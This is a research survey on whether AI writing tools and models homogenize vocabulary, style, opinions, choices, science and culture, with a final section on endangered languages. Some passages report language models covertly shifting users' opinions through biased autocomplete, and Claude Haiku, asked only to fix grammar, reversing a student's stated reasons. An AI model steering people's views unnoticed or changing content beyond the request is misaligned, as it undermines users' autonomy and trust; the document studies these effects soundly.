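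In tests of real models, how much preference training narrows their answers depends on what researchers measure. In Parikh's test of OLMo 3.1, the share of one-word answers that matched the most common answer among other models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after training on sample answers. Some of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions. Preference training then added only four percentage points. Qiu and colleagues found a larger effect with longer answers. The average distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, a model from 2024, fell from 0.252 to 0.172 during preference training.

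Raters may also prefer conventional writing to unusual writing of the same quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to favor answers that a base model finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings does not solve this, because the additional raters have the same taste. This taste would reinforce the preferences that Fortier and colleagues found. If a base model already tends to mention rivers, raters would approve of answers that mention them. Researchers have measured this taste, but they can only guess how much of the similarity between different companies' models it explains.

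None of these causes makes a particular degree of sameness inevitable. DeepSeek built its v3-0324 and v3.2 models on the same base, but trained v3.2 further. In Parikh's census, v3.2 was the third most unusual of the 105 models, and its answers were on average about a third as likely as v3-0324's to match those of other models. Much of the difference disappeared when Parikh set the randomness of the answers to zero. The later training had mainly widened the range of answers the model gave, and changed its most likely answer much less.

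## Whether writing is becoming more alike

People who write with AI choose among its suggestions, edit them and add their own material, so their texts could stay varied even if the models are alike. Researchers have tested this with experiments, in which they decide who gets AI help, and with large collections of text from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

An early experiment found that access to AI ideas improved writers' stories but made the stories more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They rated stories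 by writers with access to five ideas as 8.1% more novel and 9% more useful than stories by people who wrote alone, where "useful" meant suited to the audience and likely to make a publishable book. Writers who had scored low on a test of creativity gained the most, and with access to five ideas, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers.

The assisted stories were also more alike. Software compared the meaning of each story with the average of the others in its group and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range, though the range is a rough yardstick because it depends on just the two most extreme stories. Choosing among several ideas did little to restore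 variety, as one would expect if all the ideas came from a single model that produces some far more often than others.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is individually best and the group is worse off. An editor who needs one good story should be glad if its writer used AI, but an editor who needs a hundred for an anthology may wish that most of the writers had not. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Doshi, Hauser and their coauthors describe the same combination of better individual work and less collective variety in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

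### The average across experiments

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, meaning that AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen assisted piece would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted one 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Journals' tendency to publish striking results did not explain the difference.

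The size of the effect depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. It was smaller in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on the ones a model offers. Much of what people use AI for at work and at school is more like the transportation problem, so experiments with open-ended tests may underestimate the effect in ordinary use.

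A few of the 19 studies compared essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common, and these also showed a small loss of variety. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider that result tentative because it comes from so few studies. They say the same of signs that the similarity persists after people stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also reported this lasting similarity.

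### Indian and American writers

An average effect does not show whose way of writing the others move toward. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half the participants saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

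When participants wrote with AI suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts also became more alike within each country. To see which group's style changed more, the researchers compared texts by Indians who had suggestions with texts by Americans who didn't, and the reverse. AI moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unassisted style (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing toward Indians' (*d* = 0.12), but both effects are small. The results are also less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests count thousands of pairs of texts as independent evidence when only 118 people wrote them.

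Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to judge whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the program could barely distinguish Indian from American writers in the assisted emails. Better grammar does not seem to explain this, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. But the email result is based on only 65 assisted messages.

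The descriptions changed too. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions mentioned worshiping the goddess Laxmi and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, accepted phrases about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". It is less clear that AI changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians who had suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, and none without suggestions did, but the share who chose Christmas was nearly the same, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them.

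Scientific writing also seems to be becoming more uniform. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compares published papers with a benchmark of scientific writing from the United States. Across fields and countries, papers written with AI were closer to the benchmark than papers written without it. Researchers whose first language is not English are among the most active users of these tools, and they have the most to gain, because journals have long favored native speakers. A researcher who no longer has to pay an editor may well think a more uniform literature is worth it, so those who count the convergence as a loss have to weigh it against this benefit.

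### Stories, news and research abstracts

Experiments can show that AI makes writing more alike, but not how far this has happened outside the laboratory. Sourati and colleagues looked for evidence of that in more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Most of the texts came from three sources: 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computational linguistics and computer vision papers from the preprint site arXiv.

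The researchers scored the complexity of each text on five measures, including the number of distinct words as a share of all its words, the number of words it used only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month they then calculated the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A low variance means that most texts were about equally complex.

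Variance might have been changing anyway, so they fitted a model that separates the older trend from anything that began with ChatGPT:

variance = constant + *a* × time + *b* × launched + *c* × time since launch

Here "launched" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterward. The number *a* is the existing trend, *b* is any sudden jump at the release, and *c* is the change in the trend from then on.

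| Source | Existing trend (*a*) | Jump at release (*b*) | Change in trend afterward (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Falling | No clear jump | Fell faster |
| Patch | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Turned downward |
| Reddit | No clear trend | No clear jump | Turned downward |

All three sources became less varied after ChatGPT's release, but the arXiv abstracts were already becoming more uniform before it. In the model, their variance fell nearly three times as fast after the release, but the earlier cause may have grown stronger for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The sharp drop at Patch is also puzzling, because few local reporters could have changed how they wrote within weeks. A change in the mix of articles on the site could have produced a similar drop.

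A second test connects the decline more directly to AI. Sourati and colleagues used a detector called Binoculars, which flags text whose wording is unusually predictable, to estimate how much of each month's writing came from a model. They then checked whether past AI use and past variance together predicted the variance better than past variance alone. They did for arXiv and Reddit, but the link for Patch was not statistically significant. The Patch data end only a year after ChatGPT's release, so the test could easily have missed a real link.

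The positive result for Reddit is fragile too. The test used the previous 20 months of both series to predict each month, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data. Noise can easily look like a pattern under those conditions. The arXiv test used only the previous five months and is more trustworthy, though its result (*p* = .036) is not far below the usual threshold of .05. Even a reliable link of this kind would show only that AI use came first, since something else could have caused both changes.

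### What happens when a model polishes a text

To see what the models do by themselves, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. They gave neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or use the best grammar. This experiment produced the study's best-known result, a 21 to 50% fall in variance.

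The upper figure comes from a single case, in which Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. The main results cover twelve combinations of model, instruction and source. Variance fell in eleven of them and rose by about 23% in the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. Ten of the falls were statistically significant, and eight of those were between 21 and 31%. The change in variance is also larger than the change a reader would notice, because variance squares each distance from the average. A 21% fall in variance shortens the typical distance by about 11%, and a 50% fall by about 29%.

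The models barely changed the meaning of the texts. Four of the researchers compared 20 stories with their rewritten versions and rated their similarity in meaning at an average of 2.97 out of 3. The experiment is therefore evidence about style and has almost no bearing on ideas, which came from the human writers. It also assumes that people accept a complete rewrite, whereas many will keep some sentences and reject others. Companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may reduce variation in style more or less than these did.

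Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hides an author's personal traits. They trained programs to guess an author's age group, gender, party or personality from the original texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy scores fell by about six percentage points on average. The score for age fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The programs also mistook more authors for older people, men and Democrats.

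This part of the study probably overstates the loss. A program that has learned the clues in one style will do worse on any other style, even if the new one contains just as many clues. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new program on the assisted texts, and its accuracy still fell. Some of the links between words and personality also changed very little. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists among those that rewriting weakened, was already weak at 0.064 and fell only to 0.055.

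### The words that models favor

Vocabulary is the most visible sign of AI in published writing. Scientists began to use "delve", "underscore" and "intricate" far more often after 2022. A team writing in the journal *Science Advances* used such sudden changes to estimate that authors had run at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 through an AI model, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*.

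*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) extended this research to news. For each language, Juzek gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, and compared the model's endings with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with that meaning were among the words most typical of the model's endings in 24 of the 34 languages, including Chinese, Finnish and Turkish.

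Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in the news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of a comparison set of ordinary words fell by 4.5%. The increase was 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 25.5% in English. In the ten languages with records back to 2012, the frequency of such words had often been rising slowly before ChatGPT and rose faster after it.

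These percentages describe rare words. If 16 in every 100,000 sentence endings contain "emphasize", a rise of a quarter adds four more. The average rise is smaller, at 9.9%, when the list includes 50 words per language. Juzek could not control for changes in which news sites the collection covered, and describes the link with AI as a correlation. He also points out that the results do not show languages becoming more similar overall. German and Romanian can both use their own word for "emphasize" more often without their grammar, idioms or remaining vocabulary becoming more alike.

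A common source could still push many languages in the same direction, and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains how this might happen. If models learn the words they overuse during preference training, and most of the ratings concern English text, then the words they overuse in other languages should be translations of the English ones or similarly formal words. Korean was one of the languages in which Juzek found a fall (22%), though he suspected that the mix of news sources caused it. The later study describes a shift in Korean academic writing, so the fall in news is not good evidence that Korean is unaffected.

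The preferences also differ between companies' models. Juzek's ranking of the English words that GPT overuses correlated strongly with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku (0.85) but only moderately with the one for Google's Gemini (0.46). If people used the three more evenly for writing, the words each one overuses would probably spread less.

### A test that found no loss of variety

*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) found no narrowing of vocabulary. It compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024, drawn from 20 English-speaking countries. Words typical of AI rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text, but two standard measures of lexical diversity hardly changed, and a third rose from 214 to 255, which suggests more variety.

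This need not contradict Sourati and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Fitterer and colleagues compared the number of different words in an article with its total number of words. That measures variety within each article, whereas homogenization is a loss of variety between articles. Each article can become more varied while all of them grow more alike, as the ten towns did when they traded recipes.

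The same thing happened among the Indian writers. Without AI, their texts repeated words more often than the Americans' did. AI suggestions widened the vocabulary of each text until the difference between the two countries disappeared, so individual texts became more varied as the groups became more alike. AI can also narrow a text's vocabulary. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that papers modified by models used longer but less varied words. Twenty experts still found AI-improved texts more understandable and exciting overall.

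Fitterer and colleagues doubt that their measures suit the question, and they mention tracking regional words as one alternative. Counting these words would show whether Nigerian and Scottish newspapers were losing their local expressions, even if every article's vocabulary remained as rich as before. For people who regard the loss of a dialect as a catastrophe in itself, that count would be far more informative than the frequency of "delve".

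### Vocabulary, style and ideas

Vocabulary, style and ideas can converge separately, though people often cite these studies as if they all supported one claim. Members of parliament can use the same stock phrase and still vote against each other, and two students can make the same argument, one in short, blunt sentences and the other in long, ornate ones.

| What became more alike | Main studies | Strength of the evidence |
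|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Juzek; Fitterer and colleagues | Strong that words models favor have spread in English; weaker in other languages, and mostly correlational in news |
| Style | Sourati and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues | Good in experiments; moderate for published writing, where the part due to AI is uncertain |
| Ideas | Doshi and Hauser; de Rooij and Biskjaer | Good for short tasks in experiments, with a small average effect; thin for published work |

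Agarwal and colleagues scored similarity with software that responds to both content and phrasing, so some of the convergence they found may be in subject matter rather than style. The emails are their best evidence about style because every writer was making the same request.

Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports that researchers worry about AI homogenizing "culture and cognition". The evidence about ideas is the most relevant to that worry and to the fear that humanity will lose its ability to notice moral mistakes, but it mostly concerns story plots and suggestions for solving practical problems. Trials in which AI changed what writers argued come closer to measuring convictions.

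One reason a loss of variety may be hard to see in published writing so far is that similarity is measured between pairs of texts, and a pair is most affected when both authors used AI. If 13.5% of biomedical abstracts were written with AI, only about 1.8% of random pairs consist of two such abstracts (0.135²). At 50% the share would be 25%, and at 90% it would be 81%. Pairs in which only one author used AI can also become more alike, as they did among the Indians and Americans, but by less. Similarity across a whole literature could therefore grow faster than AI use, and a small effect in 2024 is weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

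## Whether beliefs, choices and research are narrowing

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, warned in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that AI could make people's thoughts, as well as their words, more alike. Naaman also said that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. That is a different effect, because a rise in a candidate's support from 49.9% to 50.1% changes the winner but leaves voters as divided as before.

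A model homogenizes opinion only if it brings people's views closer together. Suppose that 10% of a population supports a policy and a model raises that to 30%. The chance that two people drawn at random disagree (twice the product of the shares who do and don't support the policy) rises from 18% to 42%. If support instead starts at 50% and rises to 70%, the chance falls from 50% to 42%. The same 20-point shift can therefore increase or reduce disagreement, depending on where support started.

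Almost no study does everything needed to show that AI narrows people's views. Researchers would have to measure how much views vary before and after people use AI, and include a comparison group without AI, because opinions drift anyway. They would also have to ask people what they think, since an essay written with AI may not express its author's opinion.

### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They barred 45 participants from using AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among those allowed to use it, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model.

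The heavy users avoided taking a side more often than the group without AI. Another model classified the essays, and the share of neutral ones was 68.9% higher among heavy users, a relative increase that would raise a share of 30% to about 51%. Heavy users also argued more from statistics and expert opinion, and their essays contained about half as many pronouns, a sign that they wrote less about their own lives. On a map that placed essays with similar meanings close together, the unaided essays were widely scattered, and the light users' essays were spread out in much the same way. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area that contained no unaided essays.

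The positions in the heavy users' essays bunched together in the middle. The trial cannot show whether their beliefs did too, because participants answered questions beforehand about AI and writing, not about money and happiness. Some may have had firm opinions and accepted a noncommittal essay because it was good enough. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the unaided writers rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them.

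Participants also chose how much to use the model. People with no strong view about money may have used it more, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Only the comparison between all 55 people with access and the 45 without was randomized. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the unaided group did, access to AI raised the neutral share by about a third, an effect too small to establish with 100 participants.

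A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 students had written essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The models made larger changes than the students had and moved the essays in a common direction, whereas the students' revisions had gone in different directions. The models also often made the essays more favorable to the cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to revise the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Its revision kept the student's conclusion that America was not ready for the cars but reversed the reason for it.

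People who think moral progress depends on dissent have reason to worry about such edits. Benjamin Lay wanted his fellow Quakers to condemn slavery, and an AI assistant that made his argument more balanced would have weakened it.

### Opinions that follow autocomplete

Naaman's group measured writers' opinions directly in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

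Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favorable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Only 10% of participants who agreed with their assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

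This is clear evidence of influence, but the two assistants together probably made opinion more varied. They left the two groups 0.41 standard deviations apart. If the spread within each group stayed the same, the combined variance would be about 4% larger than either group's alone (1 + 0.205²).

The group's later experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, involved 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how 1,485 of them wrote about standardized testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who saw GPT-3.5 suggestions favoring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward it. People who only read the same arguments in a list moved less.

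In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved toward the side GPT-4 had been told to take, and warning people about the bias made no difference. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded within days.

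An average shift of half a point can occur with or without narrowing. Suppose opinion averages 3 on the five-point scale and the assistant argues for 5. If everyone moves a quarter of the way to 5, the average rises by half a point and the standard deviation falls by a quarter. If everyone instead moves up half a point (ignoring those already near the top), the average rises by the same amount but the standard deviation doesn't change. The second experiment recorded people's earlier opinions, so its data could show whether those who disagreed most with the assistant also moved the most, as they would in the first case.

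In all these experiments the researchers chose the bias and made it strong. Commercial assistants are usually less one-sided, but they reach many more people, and models from different companies tend to give similar answers. If these models share a mild leaning, they push a large population the same way, whereas opposite leanings would be more likely to divide people into camps, as the two assistants did.

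AI can also narrow what people argue about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,291 writing sessions on the social media question and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups appeared to cover a narrower range of topics than unaided writers, but the evidence is a flattened map of the sentences, which is only a rough guide to how varied they were. One-sided assistants also suggest fewer topics than balanced ones would.

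The interviews help explain the effect. Suggestions appeared whenever writers paused, often before they had worked out what to say, and they then considered whether to agree. One participant said that after reading a suggestion, "I started thinking less about the pros." Another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without help. The assistant broadened that person's thinking, but it was suggesting the same points to other writers.

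Some participants disagreed with the suggestions and wrote rebuttals, so they kept their own opinions but still took their topics from the assistant. A population could stay divided on every question that appears in the models' suggestions and stop discussing questions that don't. Researchers could look for objections that people no longer raise by comparing the topics that writers cover with and without an assistant.

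### Choices that people hand over

Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, told CBS News that language models predict what is most likely and "by definition, that's average" (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). She concluded that the models homogenize decisions, such as which film to watch or what color to paint a wall. The study behind this claim, *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), is mainly about AI agents that make choices on people's behalf.

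The researchers first used records from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. They showed GPT-4o pairs of pages that a user already followed and asked it to choose one, then compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. A generic agent, given no information about the user, slightly favored popular pages (*d* = 0.21). A personalized agent, given a profile of the user, favored them less (*d* = 0.08), but its choices covered a narrower range of subjects than the generic agent's.

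In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents based on GPT-5 mini chose the same number of items for each person. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

| What the researchers measured | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the chosen items were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across genres | +0.29 | No clear difference |
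| Variety in the items' descriptions | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent made people's lists more alike but each list more varied than the one its owner had put together, much as trading recipes did for the ten towns. It had no information about these people, so it had no basis for giving them different lists. Waldron, who cares about the range within one person's reach, could regard the added variety as a gain. The personalized agent chose less popular items than people chose for themselves, but kept each person within a narrower range. Matz's warning about average choices therefore fits generic agents well, while the danger from personalized agents is that each person explores less.

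A personalized agent may also misjudge how adventurous someone is. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. The main exception was agents that had seen the person's other choices in the same field, such as other films. Agents also made narrower and more conventional choices when they picked items one at a time. Picking one at a time is probably closer to ordinary use, since most people want one film for the evening rather than a list of twelve.

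When ChatGPT only sorted the lists and participants made the decision themselves, their choices were about as unusual and varied as when the order was random. How much AI narrows taste may therefore depend more on how many people let it choose for them than on how many consult it.

### The topics that scientists study

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examines 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a program to recognize papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

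Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects 1.37 years earlier. These advantages may arise because ambitious or well-funded scientists are more likely to take up AI, though they remained among scientists with similar early careers.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a program that represents each paper as a point, with papers on related subjects close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The typical diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

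Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so scientists were building less on one another's work. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds" around popular problems, where people may duplicate work without knowing it. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and that differences in funding priority explained almost none of this pattern. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce, may therefore get less attention.

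The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share any method probably cover less ground than the rest of science, and the same might be true of papers that use electron microscopes. Adding AI papers to the literature cannot reduce what it covers. Science as a whole would narrow only if researchers gave up other topics to work on ones that suit AI, and the comparison doesn't show how often that happens. AI papers made up 0.75% of papers over the whole period, so they could not have displaced much other work, though their share is growing quickly.

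The AI used in these papers was also mostly something other than chatbots, and the most common methods included older statistical techniques and neural networks for analyzing images. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers from the chatbot era but call that analysis preliminary. Their main results are about tools that need large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot can suggest a hypothesis in a field with hardly any data.

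In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Requarth (2026) blames much of the narrowing of research on how institutions reward scientists. Only about 19% of grant applications to the main British funding body succeed, and universities judge researchers by how much they publish. Scientists under that pressure choose safe projects, and AI helps them finish more of these projects. If Requarth is right, funders could widen the range of research by changing what they reward, even if the models stayed the same.

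Chatbots may have a more direct effect through peer review, in which scientists judge whether a paper should be published. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a leading AI conference in 2026, although its rules forbade this. They compared human and AI reviews of the same 9,000 papers. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability, while human reviewers paid more attention to clarity and relevance. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. If models write most reviews, researchers everywhere will have reason to satisfy the same criteria. That would push research to become narrower, but no one has yet measured its effect on which projects scientists choose.

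### When AI adds variety

One large experiment found that seeing AI ideas can make people's own ideas more varied. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers from 48 countries for creative uses of everyday objects, like a tire or a shoe. Each person saw examples before answering. In the comparison group, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other groups, ideas from GPT-3.5 replaced a few or many of them. Each new answer then became an example for later participants, in chains of 20 people.

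Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, whether or not the researchers labeled the examples as AI. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means one group always scores higher, the gaps in variety were 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. A small number of AI examples had little or no effect. The ideas were no more creative on average.

This result differs from those of the experiments in which AI made stories more alike, largely because the comparison groups were different. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who had AI ideas with writers who worked alone. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, people without AI saw one another's answers, and their ideas grew more alike as the chain went on. The AI examples came from outside the chain and interrupted this drift. A model should therefore add variety to a group whose ideas are less varied than the model's, and reduce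 it in a group whose ideas are more varied.

Participants in the chains also saw several AI ideas at once, mixed with other people's, and had to produce something of their own, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for a story idea and could build directly on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for an answer and uses it resembles those writers, while a team that adds a page of AI suggestions to its own resembles the chains. But the chains lasted only 20 steps. If every team in the world drew on the same AI suggestions for years, those suggestions could become what they all had in common.

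The board game Go shows both possibilities. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals took up openings that teachers had long discouraged, such as invading a corner very early. They learned strategies from AI that human players had overlooked for centuries. But players who train with similar programs can learn the same openings, so the game may gain new ideas while individual styles become harder to tell apart.

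### Values and daily practices

None of these studies followed people's values or ways of life for years. Most of the opinion experiments lasted minutes, used American participants and covered one question per person. Cultural narrowing would show up as lasting changes in how people raise children, worship, eat, marry and treat strangers.

For decades, surveys have asked people in many countries the same questions about their values. If future rounds also recorded how much each person uses AI, researchers could study how AI use relates to the variation in answers within and between countries. The results would be hard to interpret, because heavy users probably differ from other people in age, education and income. Randomized trials lasting a year or more would give better evidence, but over a billion people already use AI models, so it is getting harder to find participants willing to go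 without them.

Practices can be measured too. In *Temperature Zero for Culture*, the blogger Leek (2026) classified 18,000 places to eat on 640 London shopping streets by cuisine and compared the streets in pairs. Two random streets shared almost half their mix of cuisines, and the streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive. Leek suspects that the software chains use to choose sites contributes to the similarity. The figures come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the streets are becoming more alike, and they have little to do with language models. Repeating the count every few years in London, Lagos, Lima and Jakarta would show whether local food was disappearing.

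Baby names would be even easier to study. Many governments publish them every year, and the records often go back decades before ChatGPT, so researchers could separate a new change from an old trend. They could calculate the effective number of names in each country and the overlap between countries. If names became less varied within countries or overlapped more between them, and the change was largest where parents ask chatbots for suggestions, that would be early evidence that AI was changing a custom as well as the way people write about it.

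## What AI does to endangered languages

Most studies of AI and writing measure variety within English. AI could also speed up or slow down the decline in the number of languages, which began before AI. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, a reference catalog of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) gives a total of 7,159 and reports that 3,193 of these are endangered and 3,479 are stable. Governments, schools and the media use the remaining 487.

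### How a language loses its speakers

A language can disappear even when the community that spoke it survives. The decline usually begins when parents start speaking a more dominant language to their children. People then stop needing the old language at work or in shops, and eventually only elderly relatives speak it among themselves. When they die, it has no native speakers left.

The number of speakers is therefore an incomplete guide to how safe a language is. Domari has more than a quarter of a million speakers but is endangered because adults do not reliably pass it on. Neko and Mato, two Papuan languages each spoken in only a few villages, are not considered endangered.

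Suppose that each generation has as many children as the one before, and that a share *p* of speakers' children learn the language. If nobody else learns it, then after *n* generations

number of speakers = starting number × *p*ⁿ

If 10,000 people speak a language and 60% of each generation's children learn it, 2,160 people will speak it after three generations. At 90%, there would be 7,290. To change the number of native speakers much, AI would have to change the share of children who learn the language.

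### The forecast without AI

Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) provide the best available baseline in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*. They examined 6,511 languages and 51 possible influences on them, none of which was AI. For languages that fewer children were learning, they used the ages of the remaining speakers to predict when the last speaker would die. They forecast that the rate of loss would at least triple within 40 years, and that at least 1,500 languages would no longer be spoken by the end of the century unless communities and governments intervened.

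That is about 19 languages a year, roughly a third of the rate implied by the estimate McWhorter cites. But the forecast leaves out any language that children were still learning normally, and some of those will decline too.

Much of the loss will happen however AI develops. A language whose youngest native speaker is 40 today will probably have no native speakers left by 2080 unless children start learning it again. AI could make more difference to languages that some children still learn. Using the same research, *The Scientific and Cultural Cost of Convenience Sampling* reports that an average of 72 languages a year will lose their last child speakers. An effect of AI should appear in that figure decades before it appears in the number of living languages.

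Bromham and colleagues also found that having few native speakers was the strongest predictor of language endangerment. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads, where people spent more years in school, and where neighboring languages were endangered. Roads may matter because they connect remote villages with towns whose trade and government use another language. Schools often teach only in the national language, and some discourage children from speaking any other.

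Contact between languages did not seem harmful in itself. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered on average, perhaps because people in such places often learn a neighbor's language without giving up their own.

These are associations, and the model explains only 34% of the variation in endangerment. It cannot fully account for past massacres or for governments that punished people for speaking their language. The schooling figures are national averages, although a study of one Indigenous community in northern Australia found the same pattern.

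The results still suggest asking whether a chatbot's English is more like a neighbor's language or a school that teaches only in the national language. If people treat it like a neighbor's language, as a useful addition to their own, there is little reason for alarm. There is more reason if the chatbot works like the school, because children would then spend hours a day in a setting where their own language is no use.

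### The gap between large and small languages

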